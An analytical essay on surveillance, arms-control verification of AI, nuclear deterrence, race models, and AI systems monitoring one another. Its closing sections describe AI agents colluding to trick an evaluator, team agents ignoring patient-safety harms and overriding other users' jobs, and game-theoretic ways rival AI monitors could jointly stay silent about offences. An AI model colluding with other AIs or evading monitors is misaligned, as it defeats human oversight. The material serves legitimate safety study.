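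One failure does not refute a statistical tendency, but this one shows what kind of information was missing. Everyone could see the tanks, but the images did not settle whether Putin meant to use them or how hard Ukraine would fight. The images were more useful once the war had begun, when they helped Ukraine find Russian columns and helped other governments agree on sanctions.

Because better sensors are also useful in battle, they may not always reduce tensions. Elliott School of International Affairs' *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024) describes research by the historian Aaron Bateman, who used declassified documents to show that American reconnaissance satellites were also part of a search for a military edge over the Soviet Union. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that small satellites and AI help a state check an agreement, but that the same information can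 help it win a war. In terms of the two thresholds, a better sensor makes a deal easier if it lets a state verify compliance from outside, but harder if it lets inspectors learn more secrets per visit.

### Checking an agreement on AI

States might want to limit AI for much the same reason they limit missiles. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, worry that developers racing to be first would spend less on safety and refuse to wait for tests. They also share Nielsen's worry that superintelligence could make mass destruction cheap.

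Most proposals start with hardware, because inspectors could not search a country for machine intelligence directly. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. An agency could record each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner said. This is much harder for chips already sold. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls.

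Large data centres are easier to find than small groups of chips. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100s, a leading chip in 2023, draw roughly 140 megawatts including cooling, and satellite images can show the buildings and power equipment this requires. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary office building.

Inspectors cannot tell what the chips are being used for just from knowing where they are. A developer could save regular snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors can repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the calculation and see whether they get the same result. Inspectors could also check a random sample of chips for undeclared work. If 1 per cent of the chips at a site were being used for something forbidden, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But sampling works only at sites the inspectors know about,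 and only if a chip's record of its work is hard to falsify. Training is also becoming harder to tell from ordinary use, because much of it now consists of a model writing answers to practice problems.

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It would also monitor runs above 10²² calculations and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

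These numbers fit together fairly well. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. But a government that hid 100 such groups and linked them perfectly could do it in 18 days. Real links between distant sites would be slower, but 1,600 chips is a small number compared with estimates of how many are smuggled. A fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after four years a permitted run could do what had once taken 81 times as much computing. MIRI's proposal therefore also bans some research, but that ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips.

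*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. If a cheating state had a 50 per cent chance of getting past each layer, and those chances were independent, it would get past all six less than 2 per cent of the time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that some of the devices do not exist yet and that nobody has tested others against a determined opponent.

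Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, though the most demanding ones would need intrusive access and one to three years of preparation. The Oxford and RAND conclusions are compatible, because an agreement to test models before release requires much less of inspectors than a worldwide ban on large training runs.

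Neither method of checking removes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, which may be unusually severe for AI. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, whereas an inspector who sees a missile does not gain possession of it. The chips in a data centre may also serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and the more closely a technology is integrated into both, the more unrelated secrets an inspector will see. Cryptographic proofs might one day let a developer show that it had followed the rules without handing over the weights.

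AI may also make a cheat more likely to finish before its rival can react. In the earlier example, the chance of this was 20 per cent, and the required chance of detection was 44 per cent. If AI raised the cheat's chance to 30 per cent, the required chance of detection would rise to 79 per cent, just below the 80 per cent at which openness became unsafe. The prize for cheating may also be larger. An article in War on the Rocks points out that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, whereas the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly.

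People may be easier to monitor than chips. A secret project would need many researchers and engineers, and, as with a coup, each extra person makes a leak more likely. Universal mutual surveillance would make exposure even more likely, since foreigners could see where the country's best researchers went each morning. A government with one-way surveillance, by contrast, could identify an engineer who was considering a leak and stop the message before it reached an inspector.

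## When visible weapons and visible progress invite attack

If rival governments discover a secret weapons project, they can object before it is finished, but they also learn where to attack it. The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons, because the states that own them count on keeping some hidden.

States deter nuclear attacks with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. A state can lose most of its weapons and still have this ability. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses a single submarine could lose all its large cities.

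### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has ten mobile missile launchers, and an attacker has an independent chance *q* of finding and destroying each one. The chance that none survives is *q*^10.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

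Destroying half of an enemy's launchers would be a triumph in an ordinary war, but here it leaves the attacker almost certain to face retaliation. The last few percentage points of the attacker's success rate therefore matter most, and the defender can offset gains there by building more launchers. If the defender has 50, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one has only a 61 per cent chance of destroying them all.

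Real launchers tend to survive or be destroyed together, because they share designs and routines, and the attacker uses the same satellites and software against all of them. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the software recognises this type of launcher every time, and a 5 per cent chance that camouflage defeats it every time. Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance that all ten are destroyed is now 95 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if they were independent. If the software has only a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten are destroyed is 50 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if they were independent. Correlation therefore makes a disarming strike look more feasible, but it also means that all ten launchers survive if the software doesn't work. Countries protect themselves by keeping different kinds of weapons, because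 a method that finds trucks may not find submarines.

Without an exemption for the armed forces, universal mutual surveillance would expose every launcher and submarine at once. Two rivals exposed in this way would each have a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted war, because the side that waited might have nothing left to strike with. Each could also watch the other's commanders, which would give some warning, but a land-based missile takes only about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A government that saw suspicious preparations might fire before it lost its weapons, and sometimes it would do so when the other side had not planned to attack.

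### Whether AI will find the hidden weapons

AI and better sensors might reveal where a state's submarines are, even though no state plans to publish their positions. In a March 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that second-strike capability will probably survive. They accept that AI could search satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts, which would greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search. But seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. On land, defenders can hang netting over roads or build decoys without advanced AI.

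They also point out that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. An American president who ordered a strike because an AI appeared to have located every Chinese weapon would risk losing American cities if the AI was wrong. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well, but never well enough to count on destroying them all.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the expense of defenses has protected nuclear deterrence more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 for the leading country only, that country would have the advantage instead. It could also afford dense networks of satellites and underwater drones to look for submarines.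 Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

The evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is thin. At the two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, research and administration make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made all of that free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale also expects parts to become cheaper, and expects larger savings on military products because they involve more paperwork. But a tenfold fall would still require large savings in materials and factory work, which AI cannot achieve through desk work alone. Even a threefold fall would matter if the defender's costs stayed the same, though defences such as nets and decoys are already cheap.

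China's nuclear arsenal shows that a large force can be more exposed than it looks. Private researchers found its new silo fields in commercial satellite images. In a model from *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a commentary by the Washington think tank CSIS, an accurate American nuclear strike would be expected to leave none of China's silo-based missiles today and no more than two or three in 2035. Mobile launchers are more likely to survive if China has dispersed them on high alert, but an American strike in the 2030s might still leave at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

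CSIS also describes Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025, which combined years of spying with smuggled drones and air strikes. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 missiles and the next waves only tens, so the campaign reduced the retaliation but came nowhere near preventing it, which would have been a catastrophic failure against a nuclear-armed state. CSIS thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit China's weakness, partly because the US would have to keep about half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia.

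Whether 30 surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack is a political question. Most academic specialists think they are, Winter-Levy explains, because even a tenth of an arsenal would devastate the attacker. But American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20, and so has valued the ability to destroy part of an enemy's force. On that view, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a perfect strike possible. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

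The two camps agree that fear alone could do a lot of damage. Pimpale expects worried states to build more weapons and to rely more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack. Winter-Levy adds that they might let junior officers decide when to fire, or drive their launchers faster, and both would make accidents more likely. He also notes that if a country learned to extract more from intelligence it already collected, its rival might not notice. Openness about these capabilities would help, because a state that knew how well others could find its launchers could improve its decoys in time, and would have less reason to panic if the sensors were poor. But universal mutual surveillance would expose the launchers too, and deterrence is safest when only the sensors are visible.

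### Why seeing a rival's progress can make a race riskier

States may also compete to develop a technology that nobody has yet, and then openness reveals how far each has got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of such a race in which rivals who can see each other's progress often take more risks than rivals who can't.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

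Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, both choose complete safety.

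If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams expect to win and can be careful, while weak teams take risks. With the same numbers, a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75. A dangerous AI wins only if every team is weak.

Now suppose the two teams can see each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 and 1.3. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it is willing to drop all its precautions. To stay ahead, the stronger team must limit its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead. The chance of disaster is 80 per cent, compared with 25 per cent when neither team could see the other's capability. If the capabilities had been 1.9 and 0.6, openness would have helped slightly, because the leader would have known that it could take every precaution and still win.

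The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but it is hardly a practical policy because teams usually learn something about their own abilities, so the last two columns are the more useful comparison. Openness makes bitter rivals more reckless when capability matters a lot, but it can make milder rivals safer.

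The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a number *m* for how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a team has a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 99 per cent chance if *m* is 50. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners barely improves a team's chances, so even close rivals who can see each other stay fairly careful. In one high-enmity case that the paper plots, openness is the more dangerous arrangement only if *m* is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

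Luck probably matters less late in a race, when everybody knows what has to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were confident that a bomb was feasible, and the work became faster and more secret. If AI follows the same pattern, openness about capabilities would become more dangerous as the goal got closer.

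Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects of openness. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its delayed programme and had a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no such race. But many states that could build nuclear weapons have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, perhaps because everyone can see how far behind they would start. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard likewise does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The historical cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because the researchers chose them to fit and because the hurried satellite launch endangered few people outside the launch site.

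In both models, each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the other does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and start again. Restraint is harder to sustain in this model when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

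The models conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. A firm that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, but if it sees that the rival has slowed down, it can more safely slow down too. Universal mutual surveillance would reveal both. The second effect could be stronger if the rivals already wanted to stop and could respond quickly. But in *Racing to Ruin*, when firms only partly trust each other, each may keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Somewhat faster detection reduces the downside of waiting for confirmation, so it can prevent an early halt that would have happened with slower detection. Much faster detection would restore the early halt.

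Safety warnings also reveal progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a hazard and can publish it to help defenders prepare. A competitor may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own work. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Warnings are therefore weaker evidence of a lead, and the competitor may respond to only some of them. In a fully open society, where nobody could stay silent, defenders would hear of every hazard, but on Ding's assumptions the competitor would speed up whenever the laboratory really had advanced.

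The size of this effect in practice is unclear. Ding says public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI reported starting work on a famous problem about fluid flow within days of hearing rumours that others had made a breakthrough. Since rumours were enough to prompt that work, secrecy may slow such reactions less than the model suggests.

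### Deterring a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack on visible AI progress as a deterrent, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Expecting this, no state would make the bid. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack one another because an attack would destroy both sides.

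Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on rivals noticing a state's bid for dominance in time, being able to stop it, and being willing to risk retaliation. That state must also believe that its rivals will leave it alone if it holds back, or it has no reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want more transparency and inspection, so that ordinary AI projects are not mistaken for such bids.

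Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than advocates of deterrence acknowledge. Missing a real bid for dominance and sabotaging an innocent project would both be harmful. Suppose that one foreign AI project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies recognise 90 per cent of these but wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others. Only 27 per cent of suspected projects would be real bids, so nearly three in four acts of sabotage would hit an innocent target. If openness cut the rate of wrongful suspicion to 0.5 per cent, 79 per cent of suspected projects would be real bids.

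MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes three further criticisms. It is unclear which developments would cross the line, and states might be unable to monitor whether a rival had crossed it. Sabotage might not delay a project for long, which makes the threat less believable. Because the stakes and uncertainty are so high, a state could also suddenly change its judgement about whether to attack. Openness would help most with monitoring, but states would still have to decide where to draw the line, and a sabotaged laboratory would still have the knowledge it had gained.

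*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent superiority. It argues that because states would threaten sabotage anyway, rules that make the threats predictable would be better. MIRI agrees that states would not sit idle. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it doesn't answer the objection that sabotage might fail, since even a desperate government can overlook a project or be unable to stop it.

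A state that fell behind in AI would be less desperate if its nuclear weapons still protected it. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that a lead in AI would let a country dictate to a nuclear-armed rival. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have had little success in forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. A lagging state whose nuclear-armed submarines were still safe would have less fear of losing everything, and so less reason to attack its rival's AI laboratories. Exposing the submarines and the laboratories together would therefore be much more dangerous than exposing the laboratories alone.

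### An open society with a closed enemy

So far both sides have been able to see roughly the same amount. An open society with a closed enemy would be like the chess player in *The Transparent Society* who can see only part of the board. A commenter on the essay points out that the closed side might also have a panopticon at home. Its rulers would then know a great deal about both countries, while the open society would know a great deal only about itself.

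The open society could not make MAIM work, because its enemy could see and sabotage its AI projects while hiding its own. It also could not easily keep a lead, since the enemy could copy whatever the open society's researchers discovered.

The essay imagines an open society ten times richer than a closed one. That would be a large advantage, but not an overwhelming one. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's. If the closed state spent 20 per cent of its output on its military and the open one spent 2 per cent, they would spend the same amount. Even if the open society started with ten times the forces, a surprise attack that destroyed 90 per cent of them would leave the two sides equal. The open society's wealth would help it much more over a long war than in the first hour.

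Openness might also prevent the war, because a transparent state can prove that it is not planning an attack. That would reassure an enemy motivated mainly by fear. But openness could do harm if the enemy wants territory, since an aggressor that knows its victim will not strike first can choose the best moment to attack.

A society that can prove its intentions also loses the ability to bluff. The same commenter imagines a government announcing that its missiles are set to fire automatically if anyone attacks, and the enemy answering "No, they're not." British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear strike destroys the country. An enemy doesn't know whether the letter orders retaliation, so it has to allow for the possibility. In an open society the enemy could read the letter, and a humane prime minister who had written "do not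 fire" would have removed the deterrent.

Bluffing can backfire. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the Americans instead believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 they had about 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Openness would have spared Khrushchev this mistake. It would also make sincere threats more convincing, since an enemy could check that a system for automatic retaliation existed. But a society would have to be willing to carry out its threats or make none.

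*The Transparent Society* suggests that countries will want nuclear weapons as long as anyone can hide one, and that probably only abolishing secrecy altogether would change this. If every country were open, they could at least verify that all the weapons were gone. If one country stayed closed, the others could not safely disarm, because it could threaten them all with even ten hidden bombs. They would have to keep their own weapons, and to protect those from a surprise attack, they would probably have to keep their submarines' locations secret from their own citizens as well as the enemy.

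## AI systems that monitor one another

Even in a world without secrets, inspectors must understand what they see to confirm that a rival has no hidden weapons. If superintelligent systems ran the laboratories and armies, people might be unable to follow the systems' work, and other AIs would have to monitor it instead. Developers already commonly use one advanced AI to monitor another, but tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that newer models are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

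### Brin's rival AIs

Brin thinks competition could restrain powerful machines as it restrains powerful people. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that courts, markets and science limit cheating by setting lawyers against lawyers, companies against companies and experts against experts. Since only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs lying, he wants them to compete and denounce one another. In Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he suggests rewarding them with electricity and memory.

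AIs cannot hold one another to account unless each has a separate identity. Brin would therefore tie every advanced AI to a particular piece of hardware, which he calls its Soul Kernel. The AI could work anywhere, but customers and other AIs could query the kernel to check its identity, and could refuse to deal with an AI that had none. Less capable AIs would need a registered one to vouch for them. Brin hopes this will prevent a few institutions from controlling all AI, stop AIs from copying themselves without limit, and keep any single system from ruling everyone.

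The scheme is attractive because the watchers would improve as fast as the AIs they watched, and because people would not have to define every offence in advance. Brin admits he doesn't know whether it will work.

His analogy with lawyers shows what mutual monitoring would need. Opposing lawyers expose each other's mistakes because their clients want incompatible things. The contest is fair only if the lawyers are about equally able, and an independent judge then decides who is right. Rival AIs would likewise need separate interests and comparable ability, and humans would have to be able to judge their accusations.

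Giving AI monitors separate interests may be hard if most AIs come from a few companies. Copies of one model would also tend to overlook the same offences, so ten copies might catch few more than one would.

Whether a reward encourages honest reports depends on how well human judges can tell true accusations from false ones. Suppose an AI gains 10 units of memory if the judges uphold its accusation and loses 10 if they reject it. If they uphold 80 per cent of true accusations and 30 per cent of false ones, the AI gains 6 units on average from a true accusation and loses 4 from a false one. But if they cannot tell the two apart, the average result is the same for both, and no choice of reward and penalty will encourage only the true ones. Some accusations are easy to check even when the offence was hard to find. For example, an AI that says its rival planted a flaw in a program can show the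 judges how to exploit the flaw. They may have nothing to check if the accusation is that the rival plans to betray people in five years.

An AI also has to believe that it will receive its reward and be allowed to keep it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law, humans and AIs will probably each have reason to destroy or permanently disempower the other, and that letting AIs make contracts and hold property would reduce this danger. Such rights would make Brin's payments more credible, but they would also give AIs the means to bribe their monitors.

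### Programs that read each other's code

Two AIs might keep a bargain without a judge if each could read the other's code. Suppose each can either keep an agreement (cooperate) or cheat (defect), with these payoffs, A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting, and the same is true of B. Both therefore defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

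In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. If both submit the same program, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players don't need to trust each other or expect to meet again.

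Requiring an exact copy makes this cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoid this problem by trying to prove how the other program will behave.

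Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. A wary program defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. A trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. If the programs can search for long enough proofs, two wary programs cooperate with each other and two trusting programs defect. These results are counterintuitive. At talks attended by about 100 computer science students and academics in total, around 95 per cent guessed wrong about the wary pair.

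The explanation relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Consider the sentence "If the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate." If the two wary programs verify it, they can also verify that they will cooperate, which is enough to make wary programs cooperate. The sentence is therefore true. The programs can follow this reasoning themselves, so they can verify the sentence, and they cooperate. The same argument with the actions swapped leads two trusting programs to prove that they will defect.

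Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they open their files to each other, each may conclude that the other is about to defect, and defect first. The organisations should therefore adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other side will cooperate, and only then open their files. The order of these steps would matter in the same way for a society moving to universal mutual surveillance.

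### How readable programs lose

A trusting program does badly against a wary one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this for one system of logic in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settling a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so they must take opposite actions. The wary program never cooperates with one that defects, because it would first need a proof of the false claim that the other program cooperates. It therefore defects and receives 3, while the trusting program cooperates and receives −1.

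Trust is even more dangerous when a program can consider only short proofs. A trusting program limited to ten-character proofs will cooperate with a program that always defects, because proving that the other program defects takes more than ten characters. A wary program with the same limit would be safe from exploitation but would miss many chances to cooperate. It also refuses to cooperate with programs whose code is too tangled to analyse, which creates an incentive to write readable code.

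Readable code can also make threats credible. Suppose A submits a program that defects half the time against any program that always cooperates with it, and always defects against anything else. If B reads this program before choosing its own, B can earn 0.5 on average by always cooperating and at most 0 otherwise, so B cooperates and A earns 2.5 on average. B could have prevented this by committing first to a program that plainly refused such deals. Transparency would then favour whichever AI committed first, and that may not be the one people want to win.

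None of this applies directly to today's AI models, because they consist of billions of learned numbers and nobody can write useful proofs about how they will treat a rival. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler program that can deal with opponents it cannot interpret. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but after about 20 levels on average, one cooperates without simulating and the rest copy it. Against a program that always defects, this program loses only 0.05 on average.

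However, an AI can be simulated only if it lets its rival run a copy of it. The rival could then test thousands of lies or attacks on the copy until one worked.

### Trials with teams of AI agents

Recent experiments show how AIs behave when several of them could notice a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases for no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

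The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating 27 of the patients with sepsis at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams of one manager and eight programmers generally sacrificed more safety than single agents did. Claude Mythos Preview teams detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. How a model behaves as a single agent therefore does not reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave.

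Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Differences in testing the program, discovering problems and trying to fix them statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but less of it in the news task.

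Mutual review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole program also failed to help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a document of safety requirements. These results are evidence against the idea that a system is safe if enough AIs are watching it. Each AI may assume that another will act, as colleagues in a laboratory may do.

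But these agents were teammates, all Claude models, and none would have gained by reporting another. The rivals Brin describes would have a stronger motive to do so. An independent ethics lead outside the normal chain of command is closer to the watchers he has in mind. In separate tasks that involved writing consulting proposals, Claude Opus 4.1 teams with such a lead scored better on ethics than a single agent.

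In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave agents separate interests by having each serve a different user. In one setting, 4 to 16 agents shared a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the users achieved 64 per cent. As groups of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission. Opus 5 agents never did, though groups usually scored higher when an agent interfered.

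Agents did not always use the information they had. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients, and in some scenarios the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls. In these scenarios, for 80 per cent of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, at least one agent eventually knew every relevant fact.

The agents also made unsupported claims about people when handling group food orders and travel bookings, in 58 per cent of runs with Opus 5 and 53 per cent with Sonnet 5. Another AI identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its judgements against those of humans, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, if agents make unsupported claims about people during routine tasks, their accusations against rivals will need careful checking.

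Several of the remedies gave more power to one agent, which is hard to reconcile with Brin's aim of preventing concentrations of power. A safety lead who can change any file also needs to be monitored. But some problems could be solved without giving one agent more power. In the clinic, clearer instructions to every agent raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the 84.3 per cent achieved by one agent handling all the patients.

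In the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran attempts that had failed to respect a user's request. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 46 per cent of reruns with no changes, 47 per cent when only a lead could place the order, and 73 per cent when the software blocked any agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Good rules can therefore sometimes replace a leader, though somebody has to write them and control the software that enforces them.

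### Would AI monitors protect one another?

Rival AIs might decide that they have more in common with one another than with people. An excerpt from Brin's 2026 book in Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity* quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who expects AI agents to start working together once they are powerful enough. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents cooperated to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Those agents shared a goal, so the incidents are only weak evidence about how rivals would behave.

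The prisoner's dilemma shows how rivals could collude. Suppose two AIs monitor each other, and both are secretly breaking the rules. Staying silent counts as cooperating, and reporting counts as defecting. If both stay silent, each gets 2. If only one reports, it gets 3, including Brin's reward, and the other gets −1. If both report, each gets 0. When neither can tell what the other will do, each does better by reporting.

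If two AIs are wary programs that can read each other, both stay silent, and raising the lone informer's payoff from 3 to 300 would not change this. Each stays silent only if it can prove that the other will too, so if one planned to report, the other would report it and it would get 0. Competition authorities break up cartels by offering immunity to the first company that confesses, which works partly because companies cannot read one another's minds. To break up a pair of readable AIs, people would have to make reporting worth more than 2 to each of them even when both reported. This would reward both offenders, and other AIs might commit offences in order to confess.

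A better remedy may be to stop monitors from reading one another's code. In experiments with a small set of programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation increased as programs learned more about each other. They also proved that if each program can change what it does without the other noticing, and neither program is chosen at random, the only stable outcome is that both defect, which for two monitors means that both report. But related models might need little information to collude. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explores cooperation between programs that are similar but not identical, and two monitors from the same company may know they are similar without seeing any code. Monitors that met repeatedly could also punish an informer later.

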